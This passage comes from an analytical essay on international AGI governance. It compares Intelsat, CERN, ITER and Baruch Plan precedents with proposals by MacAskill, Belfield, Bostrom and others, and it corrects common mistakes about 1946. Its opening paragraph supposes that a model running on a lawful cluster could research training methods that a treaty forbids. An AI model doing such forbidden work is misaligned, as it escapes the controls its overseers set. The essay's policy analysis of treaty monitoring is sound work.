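Monitoring also has to cover what existing models do. In his talk, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work. The agreement mostly avoids this problem by controlling training, on the grounds that the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is no longer safe, because AI companies now use their models for a growing share of their own research. A model running on a declared, lawful cluster could look for the more efficient training methods that the treaty forbids people to study. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and wrote that controls on inference would have to be more invasive, but their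 draft does not specify those controls.

Even without that addition, a great power would give up its freedom to leave the treaty with its chips. Scher and colleagues answer that a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade any government. They may be right about what governments should do, but they also wrote that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop.

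## Are Intelsat, CERN and ITER better models than the Baruch Plan?

The Atomic Development Authority was never created, so writers who want countries to develop advanced AI together often start from bodies that governments did create: the physics laboratory CERN, the fusion experiment ITER and Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. These bodies are good evidence that countries can share the cost and control of an expensive technology. But no country had to give up a weapon, or a programme it thought vital to its security, to join any of them.

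### What CERN and ITER pooled

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for most countries to build alone. Richer members pay more, but each state has one vote on the governing council. The richer members can accept this because CERN publishes its results, and a country loses little if the others outvote it on an accelerator.

ITER's seven members are the European Union, the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia. The European Union, which hosts the reactor in southern France, covers a little under half of the construction cost, and the others cover about 9 percent each. Members contribute mostly reactor parts, which their own companies make and which are then shipped to France, so each member spends most of its money at home and its engineers learn how to build part of a fusion plant.

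Frontier AI has the same problem of large fixed costs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes building AI computing clusters the way CERN built its accelerators. CERN's members approved one accelerator at a time, each bigger than the last, without committing to the whole series. But he thinks the comparison fails on security. Rivals can work together on particle physics or fusion because the work has few military uses, whereas frontier AI may be a vital strategic asset that members would try to steal. He concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

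Nick Bostrom has a similar worry about staff. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, he doubts that a "CERN for AGI" employing people from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could keep them from leaking code or models. He also points out that companies and governments could continue their own projects unless a separate agreement stopped them. Reaching that agreement would be the hard part, as it was in 1946.

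### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

Intelsat is a closer match for AI, because communications satellites had both commercial and strategic value. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States led the Soviet Union in communications satellites but trailed it in the space race overall. The telephone company AT&T planned its own satellite system, which would probably have served only rich countries. The US government wanted a system that also served developing countries, to win influence there. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with other countries.

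The first governments signed an interim agreement two years later, on 20 August 1964. Britain printed the text in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's quota set its share of the costs and of the satellites, and its number of votes. The parties expected to spend $200 million. Comsat managed the system under a committee of the larger members and hired other companies to build it.

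The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of telephone traffic, which favoured the United States. Forethought puts the first American quota at 60.1 percent, but the figure was probably 61. Later members could take up to 17 percent of the total, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. A quota of 60.1 percent would have fallen to 49.9, but MacAskill and Hadshar also state that the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. A quota of 61 percent would have fallen to 50.6, which is consistent with that minimum. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent between them, which leaves 30.5 percent for the Europeans if the American quota was 61.

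Ordinary decisions needed only a majority, so the United States could carry them alone, provided that members with another 8.5 points attended to make a quorum. Large contracts, including those for satellites, were among 14 subjects on which the winning side needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member had, so the United States needed 73.5. With Canada, Japan and Australia, it had 69.5 and still needed four points from Europe. If the committee remained deadlocked for 60 days, the margin for contracts needed to build the first global system fell to 8.5, and the same four countries could approve them over European objections. The members other than the United States had 39 points in total, so they could never pass anything without it.

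The allies could therefore delay some American decisions and block others, but could not impose their own. MacAskill and Hadshar report that, in practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

In return for this control, the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect on 12 February 1973 and limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes on the board. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could still block a proposal under the first rule, but under the second the other governors could overrule it unless at least three of them took its side.

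### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar draw two main conclusions from this history. The first is that a multinational project can build a technology that matters both commercially and strategically. Intelsat covered the globe within five years of its founding and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The second is that a leading country may do better with partners than alone, even if it could manage alone. The United States chose to share without serious pressure from any foreign government, because imposing a system would have reflected poorly on American leadership and because other countries had to agree to ground stations on their territory.

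They also admire how quickly Intelsat was negotiated. The United States kept the United Nations out of the negotiations because it expected the Soviet Union to stall there and developing countries to insist on one vote each. It negotiated with a small group of allies instead and left the hardest questions for the permanent agreement.

In January 2026 MacAskill turned the idea into a plain-English draft treaty as part of Forethought's proposal for an international project. Nine countries would found it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's permission to train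 a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

The United States would have 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would have 15 percent between them. Countries that kept the rules would share 10 percent, whether or not they joined, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent to other governments, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to shares, but only countries could vote.

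MacAskill classes deploying a new model as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other eight founders would have 67 percent, just enough. If the eight had equal holdings of about 1.9 percent and one of them refused, the remaining founders would have 65.1 percent and would need votes from non-founders. If four of the eight refused, the proposal would fail, although those four might own only 7.5 percent of the project. If the United States refused, the other members would have only 48 percent of the votes and could not pass this or any other decision.

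| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | MacAskill's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 percent at first | 40 percent at most | 52 percent |
| Can the US carry an ordinary decision alone? | Yes, if there is a quorum | No | Yes |
| What a major decision needs | The US and another 12.5 points | Two-thirds of the votes and four governors, or all governors but three | Two-thirds of the votes and six of nine founders |
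| Can the others overrule the US? | No | Yes, unless three governors join it | No |

A leader can therefore join without giving up control, which is the scheme's main attraction for Washington. The allies are less secure than they appear from the percentages, because companies may own shares but may not vote them. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and would meet the two-thirds test by itself. The allies would then depend entirely on the rule about six founders. MacAskill includes that rule in his summary of the proposal but leaves it out of the treaty text, presumably by oversight, and a government considering signing would want it restored.

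Votes also do little to restrain a country that can seize the machines. MacAskill would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founder a switch to shut them down. The project would encrypt its models and divide the key, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would probably protect the allies better than their votes would. But he concedes in a footnote to the newsletter version of the proposal, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that the United States might not tolerate the switches. As a fallback, he would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy them if the others break the agreement.

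### Is such a project better than the alternatives?

MacAskill compares his project with a purely American one, with private companies under regulation, and with one run by the United Nations. He expects it to make a dictatorship less likely than an American government project would, because no single country would control the most powerful AI. Other countries would also see it as more legitimate and would be more likely to get a formal share of the benefits. It might gain a longer lead by combining several countries' resources, which would give it more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But it would be more bureaucratic, and more people could leak its secrets.

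An international project would be more likely than regulated companies to have a monopoly, which would reduce racing, and governments could help protect its models from theft. But it would also concentrate power more and perhaps reduce innovation. Its main advantage over a United Nations project is that the United States might agree to it.

MacAskill no longer plans to work on the proposal and has become more hesitant about whether the world needs an international project. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will not speed up AI research so dramatically, and to the possibility that companies will solve the problem of controlling AI for commercial reasons. Either would make the case for a monopoly much weaker.

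Intelsat's promise to renegotiate is harder to apply to AI than its voting rules. In the 1960s Europeans accepted a junior role partly because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and they got better terms in 1973. MacAskill's draft would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. But if AGI is as powerful as he expects, the important decisions will be made within those five years, and a country that controlled the project throughout might have no need to bargain afterwards. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise part of this problem, noting that the United States might be less willing to trade later influence for control at the start if its advantage grew over time.

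The allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system then, but realised they lacked the technology. Today the United States relies on ASML and TSMC for its most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that supplier countries could threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China, and that allies should form a coalition before approaching Washington. He expects them to make such threats only if they believe AGI is close.

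### An allied project in which Washington decides

Belfield doubts that the United States would accept a formal vote. He rejects unanimity, one vote per country, and votes that depend partly on contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund, because they risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Under his public-private partnership, the US government would decide after informing and consulting its allies, who could object or leave.

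His model is the F-35 fighter aircraft. The United States leads the programme, one main contractor builds the aircraft, and allies contribute at one of three levels. An ally's level determines how much technology it receives, which contracts it can bid for and when it gets its planes. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The partnership would start with a pilot. Member governments would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster and train a frontier model on it. If this worked, they would build bigger clusters. Belfield would not ban private companies from training their own frontier models. But chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, so companies would have to join to stay at the frontier. Once the partnership moved to newer chips, its members' companies could have the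 old ones.

Belfield ranks this allied project against a private project and a national one on seven qualities. It comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and several of the first places depend on the idea that more countries would be able to stop a reckless decision, which is hard to reconcile with a structure in which one country makes the decisions. He answers that the United States would have to keep most of its partners reasonably content or lose their money, chips and staff. This would constrain the United States while the clusters are being built, but less so once the partnership has a model that can do much of the work.

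The history of Intelsat also suggests that Belfield dismisses voting too quickly. A country with a guaranteed majority cannot lose a weighted vote, but in 1964 the United States accepted rules that required it to win some allied support for its largest decisions. Those rules gave its partners more influence than Belfield's proposal would give the partners in his.

### Selling shares instead of signing a treaty

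Bostrom would rather leave AGI with companies and let people everywhere invest in them, a model he calls open global investment. He describes an American "AGI Corp" in which even the citizens and governments of rival countries could invest, with any one country limited to perhaps 20 percent.

His case rests on property law. Courts, shareholders and governments already know how to deal with corporations, whereas a new treaty body would take years to negotiate and might not hold. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would own part of the company and so have a personal reason to oppose its seizure. Governments also would not have to raise the money.

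Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and everyone else had none, the figure would be about 0.96. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and most people in poor countries would own nothing in either case, though he expects taxes on the profits to spread some of the gains.

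A corporation could spread its profits across the world and still be controlled by a small group if some shares carried more votes than others. Bostrom suggests three classes of share, with one, ten and a thousand votes each, though he stresses that the numbers are only illustrations. If 99 percent of the shares had one vote and 1 percent had a thousand, the owners of that 1 percent would cast 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom hopes that votes as well as profits would be widely distributed, but the companies and their government would have good reasons to prefer concentrated votes.

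The host government would still have considerable power. It could forbid a product, restrict exports or halt the development of new models. Bostrom would have it promise not to nationalise the company and would put some data centres abroad. Foreign governments could also hold keys to the American data centres, so that their computers stopped unless enough of those governments regularly renewed their consent. With that measure, his corporation would somewhat resemble MacAskill's project and would need much the same agreement between governments.

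Bostrom grants that an Intelsat for AGI would have some advantages. Foreign governments might find an official body more dignified than a corporation based in another country, and they could avoid paying American tax on their share of the profits.

### A partnership without the two leaders

All these designs leave the United States in charge, or at least as host. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for a partnership of "bridge powers" that would exclude both the United States and China. In their view, these countries must otherwise either rely on foreign AI, and risk losing access, having their data copied or facing worse terms later, or avoid it and risk falling behind economically and militarily.

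Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, Airbus, ITER and Intelsat as precedents but admit that these projects moved too slowly to be copied as they stand. They want a few core sites, contributions in money or in kind, and managers who can act without waiting for every member to agree. They leave the founders to decide who would own the models and whether to license or publish them.

Funding would be difficult. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the cluster it runs on will cost $20.6 billion. They put existing European Union commitments at more than €20 billion, which would pay for roughly one such cluster, but a developer has to keep building clusters to stay at the frontier. They hope to save money by using better methods and focusing on reliable AI for industries that cannot tolerate mistakes.

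The partnership would also need American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. Washington could refuse to sell them, so for some years the members' independence would depend on American goodwill. That makes the plan more convincing as a way to gain bargaining power than as an escape from dependency. It fits MacAskill's advice that allies organise before they negotiate, and he lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats they could make. If they carried out the threat, however, they would add another competitor to the race.

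### What these bodies left out

Unlike the Atomic Development Authority, Intelsat did not take over the dangerous part of its technology, the rockets. Its founders pooled the satellites, but the 1964 agreement excluded rocket development from the shared costs. Members could use inventions from jointly funded contracts royalty-free, except those related to launchers, according to the UK Treaty Series text. The United States was then the only member with these rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. Armed forces also kept their own satellite systems outside Intelsat.

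A frontier AI model cannot easily be divided in this way. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that military uses will matter much more for AGI than they did for satellites, and that the United States might be unwilling, or legally unable, to share the technology. They suggest limiting full access to a few trusted founders and giving later members less. That would be safer, but free access to technical knowledge was one of the main benefits Europeans got from Intelsat. A commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make it a bad idea.

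Intelsat's monopoly was also fairly weak. Members could leave the 1964 agreement on three months' notice. Under the permanent agreement, a member that wanted a separate satellite system had to submit its plans to the other members, but their findings were only recommendations, according to the United Nations Treaty Series text. Domestic and regional competitors appeared in the 1970s and 1980s. They did little harm, because a second satellite network does not endanger the first. But a single competitor could defeat the purpose of an AGI project meant to let its members slow down.

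Unlike Intelsat, ITER includes the rival powers of the United States, Russia and China. They can cooperate because fusion power is still experimental and no member has to give up its own fusion research to join. So there are precedents for allies sharing a strategic technology and for rivals sharing a less sensitive one. But none of the three bodies is a precedent for rivals sharing a strategic technology and giving up their own programmes, which is what the United States proposed in 1946 and what a worldwide monopoly on AGI would require.

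### Does leaving China out solve the problem of 1946?

The Soviet Union was not among Intelsat's founders, although it was eligible to join as a member of the International Telecommunication Union. In 1971 it launched a rival system, Intersputnik, which stayed small enough for the United States to ignore. Whether the United States could ignore China in the same way under the new proposals depends on their purpose.

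A project to build AGI with allies and share the benefits among them does not need China's consent, so it avoids the main obstacle the Baruch Plan faced in 1946. But if the aim is to stop a race, leaving China out only postpones the problem. Belfield expects China to feel threatened. He thinks a country that could not win the race would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement or resort to threats, which might include cyberattacks or strikes.

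Proponents have several answers, the best of which is that the coalition could get so far ahead that it would not need China's agreement. This answer doesn't depend on trust. Belfield would continue to deny China the best chips, and both he and MacAskill expect a long lead to give the coalition time for safety work. MacAskill thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable, and Finke estimates the American lead at about seven months. But the coalition would have to keep its lead while it paused, and a rival that feared permanent inferiority would have strong reason to steal the models or speed up its own work.

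Belfield also argues that a joint project would frighten China less than an American one. Washington would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack if it needed the cooperation of allies and companies, and the partnership could tell China when a large training run was due and share edited safety results. That might well reduce China's fear of a sudden attack, but it would do less about the slower danger that China would end up permanently weaker.

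Bostrom would let China buy shares in an American AI company, but he doesn't expect this to make rivals abandon their own projects, since a shareholder could still lose access to the most capable AI if the United States restricted exports. He thinks it might at most reduce the urgency or scale of their efforts. He adds that if great powers ever became willing to close their own projects in favour of a joint one, they might also be willing to rely on a well-regulated American company, though he concedes that China could prefer an intergovernmental body.

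MacAskill makes China the most definite offer. China could not be a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse, but it could join later. If it stayed out but trained nothing above the threshold without permission, it would still receive a share of the profits, restricted access to AI models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it joined and bought every share on sale, it would have about 24 percent of the votes, less than the third needed to block a major decision.

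China would therefore have to halt its most advanced work at the start and rely on promises from a US-controlled body. The Soviet Union objected to a similar sequence in 1946. MacAskill's terms are more generous than Baruch's in one way, since they include money and products from the beginning, but they would still let the United States keep a programme while its rival gave one up.

Intelsat's history gives some support to the hope that China might join later. The People's Republic joined Intelsat in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan's withdrawal took effect. This supports MacAskill's decision to leave Taiwan out of the founding group so that Beijing might still join, even though Taiwan produces the chips the project would need most. He would let Taiwan invest as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in return for its factories. But by 1977 the United States had lost its majority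 in Intelsat, and China did not have to give up a satellite programme to join. MacAskill would ask China to join while the United States still had 52 percent of the votes, and to stop its own frontier training first.

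## What does AI writing get wrong about the Baruch Plan?

Arguments about what China would accept often rest on what the Soviet Union refused in 1946, and writers on AI sometimes misreport that refusal. Some of their mistakes do not affect the argument, but others leave it without a basis.

Most of the examples come from three short pieces for general readers, though specialists make mistakes too. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) uses the plan to argue for an international organisation that would stop the spread of dangerous AI. Rufo Guerreschi's *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"* (2024) urges governments to try again with a better way of making treaties. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) is a blog essay, also posted on the forum LessWrong, that came out on the eightieth anniversary of Baruch's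 speech and is more doubtful about international monopolies.

### Did the Soviet Union veto the plan?

Signore Galilei writes that America's biggest rival "shoots the proposal down in the UN security council". Guerreschi also blames the veto held by the Council's five permanent members.

The vote of 30 December 1946 took place in the UNAEC. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, lists the ten countries in favour and reports that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A Soviet vote against would not have blocked the report either, since the UNAEC adopted its next report, in September 1947, despite one.

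Zaidi and Dafoe make the same mistake in the most careful study of the episode by writers on AI. They refer to "the final vote in the Security Council in December 1946", although in the same sentence they count ten "UNAEC votes" in favour. The vote can't have been in the Council, which had only eleven members, because ten votes and two abstentions make twelve. They also say that people understood the abstentions as an effective veto. That is reasonable as a political judgement, since the plan could not work without the Soviet Union and reporters already expected Gromyko to oppose it in the Council. None of their nine lessons depends on where the vote took place.

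The UNAEC and the Security Council are easy to confuse. The resolution that created the UNAEC made it accountable to the Security Council on security matters, a provision that Wu traces to Soviet negotiators. Truman (1947) pointed out in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative* that the two bodies also had almost the same members. Wu's study for Congress dates the UNAEC's first report to the end of 1947, a year late. Carnegie Endowment (2005) distinguishes the two bodies but dates the approval to 31 December, the day after the vote.

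The Soviet Union eventually used its veto, on 22 June 1948, and American officials had prepared for it. In a telegram that month, the US State Department instructed its delegation to finish the debate before July, because Ukraine would chair the Security Council in July and the Soviet Union in August. The delegation was to propose a resolution approving the UNAEC's findings. The department thought a Soviet vote in favour "unlikely". After a veto, another country would propose sending the reports to the General Assembly, and the United States would argue that this was a procedural step, which no one could veto. The Council voted nine to two for the first resolution, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine against, and the Soviet veto defeated it. Canada then introduced the second, which passed with both countries abstaining.

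Signore Galilei's main lesson, that international agreements are hard to reach, still holds after the correction, because the Soviet Union did reject the plan. But the essay adds that good people can be "negotiating in the best faith" and still fail, and 1946 is poor evidence for that. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of that year both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The 1948 telegram fits their account, since one of its stated aims was "laying bare the inadequacy of the Soviet proposals" before the General Assembly met.

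The correction weakens Guerreschi's argument more. He wants an assembly of states to draft an AI treaty by majority vote, as the American states drafted their constitution in 1787, so that no single power can block the work at the start. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, the launch post for his coalition, adds that powerful states should have more say in such an assembly. But the UNAEC also decided by majority and adopted the majority's text, and the plan still failed because the country whose consent it most needed refused. Guerreschi accepts that the AI superpowers would have to join eventually, and an assembly might well produce a better draft than a summit. But the history of 1946 doesn't support the idea that a country will join a treaty the majority drafted over its objections.

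### Did the United States offer to disarm?

ControlAI writes that the plan proposed "the complete nuclear disarmament of the US". That was the plan's intended final step, but the essay leaves out the conditions. The United States would have given up its bombs only once controls were working, and Baruch made the offer subject to American "constitutional processes", so the Senate would have had a say. He told the UNAEC that before giving up a winning weapon a country "must have more than words to reassure it", according to the text at Atomic Archive. He meant the United States, but the Soviet Union could have said the same about giving up its chance to build a bomb.

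Signore Galilei gets the order right, but its description of the American side of the bargain as a "pinky promise" is a little unfair to Baruch. He wanted the treaty to set out the stages, or at least the means of moving from one to the next, and he said the United States would hand over control of its activities as each stage required. That would have been a treaty obligation, though its weakness was that nobody had set a date for it.

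The omission matters to the argument in ControlAI's essay that the plan failed because countries resist giving up sovereignty even when that would be best for humanity. The omitted order of the steps provides a more specific explanation, because the Soviet Union would have had to open up its uranium deposits and forgo a bomb while the United States still had its own. A government could object to that without caring much about sovereignty in general.

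ControlAI also claims that in arms control, giving up such power is "largely symbolic". This is wrong for the Baruch Plan, under which states would have lost control of every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities. If the loss were symbolic, making it less embarrassing for governments might be enough, but a real loss calls for compensation or a schedule under which neither side is exposed for long.

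The essay's practical advice is mostly sensible, whatever happened in 1946. ControlAI recommends beginning with measures that build trust, such as shared technical standards and outside audits. It cites the American–Soviet SALT arms talks, in which each side could check on the other with less need for on-site inspectors. But the advice needs a further step, because an AI treaty could begin with excellent audits and still require one country to stop training its best models years before another.

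### How similar was the Soviet proposal?

Guerreschi twice calls the Soviet counterproposal "similar" to the American one. Both sides said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but they disagreed about nearly every aspect of how to get there.

The UN catalogue lists Gromyko's three-page text under a title that describes it fairly, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June, adds that states would have had six months to pass laws severely punishing violations. Each government would therefore have punished its own offenders. Gromyko also proposed two committees under the Security Council, one to exchange scientific information and the other to see that states kept the agreement, but the veto would have applied to both. No international body would have owned mines or run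 reactors.

People noticed the difference at the time. *Soviet's Proposal*, in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times (July 1946), observed that the ban would come without simultaneous inspection or sanctions unless the Security Council approved them, which seemed unlikely.

The two sides did move a little closer. In the December debate, Gromyko accepted that the control agency's inspectors should work under their own rules and decide by majority where appropriate. Kihss reports that his objection was to losing the veto over punishments. Gromyko also asked to go through the American proposals item by item. By 1948 the Soviet delegation was willing to let the ban and the controls begin at the same time. A writer arguing that agreement was closer than it looked could cite these concessions, which are better evidence than the proposal of June 1946.

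Guerreschi's argument relies heavily on the powers having wanted "similar" things, because then a clumsy procedure would be a natural explanation for their failure and a better procedure a natural remedy. But they disagreed about who should run the dangerous plants, whether to eliminate the bombs before or after the controls were in place, and who should punish a violator. A constituent assembly would have had to settle these disagreements too.

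### A licensing office or a world government?

Guerreschi describes the ADA as both weaker and stronger than the one Baruch proposed. He writes that atomic facilities would have been "built by national programs, public or private", under strict licences from the ADA. Baruch proposed licences only for safer work and wanted the ADA itself to manage the dangerous plants.

Some writers go further and describe the plan as a system of inspection. Signore Galilei avoids this mistake. The UNAEC's majority also wanted more than inspection. According to Kihss's summary, its first report had the agency manage the crucial plants as well as handle accounting, inspection and licensing.

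Correcting this mistake helps Guerreschi's case. He wants a consortium of states and companies to build a joint AI laboratory, and an authority that runs dangerous plants is a much better precedent for that than one that issues licences. The correction is less helpful to anyone who wants companies to keep their data centres, subject to international supervision, because Baruch and the consultants both rejected that arrangement for the most dangerous atomic work.

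Guerreschi also says that the plan "would have amounted to nothing less than a federal and democratic world government". He describes a governing body of eleven states, modelled on the Security Council but without the veto. Baruch's speech does not specify a governing body, though it says that staff should be competent and, as far as possible, international. Baruch proposed removing the veto only on atomic matters, as ControlAI correctly states.

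Baruch's rhetoric gives some support to the more ambitious reading of the plan. He said that countries would need a guarantee against other weapons and perhaps "against war itself", and he hoped that success in controlling atomic energy would lead to controls on other weapons of mass destruction. Guerreschi treats this hope as a provision when he writes that the plan would eventually have covered biological and chemical weapons, but the fourteen numbered measures at the end of the speech deal only with atomic energy.

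Campaigners gain little by calling the Baruch Plan a proposal for world government. The real plan was already more ambitious than anything governments are now considering for AI, and it did not require a world government. The exaggeration gives skeptics an easy objection, that governments would never agree to one.

### Whose plan was it?

Hatz groups three proposals from the 1940s: Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan. According to the review, all three would have had states hand over atomic technology to an international body with control of the raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous work. This is roughly true of the report and the plan, but not of Bohr's appeals. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz cites for the statement, write that Bohr did not specify how international control would work or what would happen to raw materials.

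The two American documents also differed in standing. Byrnes published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report (Barnard and colleagues) "not as a statement of policy", as he wrote in its foreword, whereas Baruch's version was American policy. Six days after Baruch's speech, a reporter asked Truman whether he had directed Baruch to use the earlier report. Truman confirmed only that Baruch had spoken for the United States, according to the Truman Library transcript.

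Writers on AI often overstate the rank or role of the people behind the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which makes it sound more official. Guerreschi rightly gives Oppenheimer much of the credit, but says that he wrote it with the Secretary of State and the head of the US atomic commission "at the time". Acheson was then only the Secretary's deputy, and Congress had not yet created the commission that Lilienthal later led. Signore Galilei gets their later careers right but names them as the two main authors, although the foreword credits the consultants with most of the work. Even Zaidi and Dafoe call Lilienthal joint chairman of Acheson's committee, but he chaired only the consultants.

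This confusion hardly matters for Hatz's purposes. The review uses the proposals to show that nuclear history can widen the range of policies people consider, and the Baruch Plan shows this without Bohr. The confusion is more serious for anyone who treats 1946 as a test of international ownership. States never voted on the consultants' version, only on one that followed Baruch's and included automatic punishment and the limit on the veto. An international monopoly could exist without either. But this is a weak defence of international ownership, since the Soviet Union also objected to the order of the steps, which was much the same in both versions.

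### Is the IAEA what became of the plan?

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work eleven years after Baruch's speech, could be mistaken for a late version of his plan, but most of the writers here distinguish the two. Signore Galilei calls the agency "much weaker". The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website notes that the agency came from a separate treaty, which governments agreed at a conference in 1956. The two are connected, and Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as having a legacy in nuclear safeguards, but the IAEA does not own the world's uranium or run its enrichment plants.

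Signore Galilei concludes from the contrast that an agency with limited powers of enforcement may be much easier to achieve than a single monopoly. This holds as a claim about what states will sign, since the IAEA exists and the ADA was never created. It is less persuasive as advice for AI, because the two agencies had different jobs. The ADA was supposed to leave no country with atomic weapons. By the time the IAEA opened, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had them, and disarming those countries was not part of its job. Anyone who recommends a partial agency for AI should say whether it would stop the leading developers or only keep others from catching up.

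### Which side do the mistakes help?

| Mistake | Correction | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in 1946 | It abstained in the UNAEC and used its veto in June 1948 | Both sides |
| The United States offered to disarm, with no mention of when | It would have disarmed after controls were working | Advocates |
| The Soviet Union made a similar proposal | It proposed a ban first and no international ownership | Advocates |
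| National programmes would have built dangerous plants under licence | The ADA would have managed them | Advocates |
| The plan amounted to a world government | It covered atomic energy only | Mostly critics |
| The report and the plan were the same proposal | The consultants' version never came to a vote | Mostly critics |

The mistakes that favour advocates make a second attempt seem easier, because they make the American offer look more generous, the Soviet position look closer to it, or the sacrifice look smaller. Both advocates and critics can use the supposed veto of 1946. An advocate can blame the voting rules and promise better ones, while a critic can point to a hostile rival that killed the plan with one vote. In fact, the Soviet Union abstained in 1946, and talks continued for eighteen months before it cast a veto that Washington expected. That history doesn't support either argument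 very well.

Advocates can describe the plan accurately without weakening their case much. In a 2026 fundraising post, Guerreschi correctly describes it as an American proposal to place nuclear technology under international control, which Truman's government presented on the day Donald Trump was born. But he also calls it "history's boldest treaty", although it never became a treaty.

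## Does the failure of 1946 show that a leader cannot negotiate away its lead?

The most serious argument against a new Baruch Plan does not depend on who voted where. It holds that no plan could have worked in 1946, because one country had the bomb and the other did not, and that a country ahead in AI would face the same problem. The argument has four premises:

- The leader will not disarm first.
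- The follower will not accept permanent inferiority.
- Every sequence of stages favours one side.
- Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side endangers the other.

If all four are true, better drafting will not help, because there are no terms that both sides would sign.

### Who holds these premises

Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, believed that neither side would have given way. In a recollection from about forty years later, which Zaidi and Dafoe quote, he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and he thought Stalin knew that Truman would not give up the American ones. American officials had several reasons to keep them. Groves thought the country could give up the bomb only once there was an enforceable ban on war itself, which he did not expect. Others thought the monopoly gave the United States diplomatic power while it lasted.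 The American army was also shrinking and could not have defended Europe against a Soviet invasion without atomic weapons.

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND emphasise that the Soviet Union, which was behind, refused the plan, and they would expect a similar refusal if an AI treaty locked in one country's lead. Signore Galilei's *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* attributes the Soviet refusal to fear of losing the chance to get the bomb. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara finds similar reasoning today among leaders of great powers, who often treat progress in AI as an arms race and expect countries that fall behind to lose their standing.

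Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained in 1946 about the plan's stages. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. He said Baruch was asking it to show both cards before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe think that any scheme of this kind has to proceed in stages, that each stage will help one side more than the other, and that the two sides may disagree about how much a stage is worth. But Zaidi and Dafoe call the problem "fundamentally challenging", which is weaker than calling it insoluble.

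Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic about monitoring. The American military wanted to know what the Soviet Union could do, and Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors in. He had good reason. American planners in the late 1940s had great difficulty choosing targets in the Soviet Union because they lacked intelligence, and a survey of Soviet mines and plants would have provided some. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

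### Who thinks agreement is impossible?

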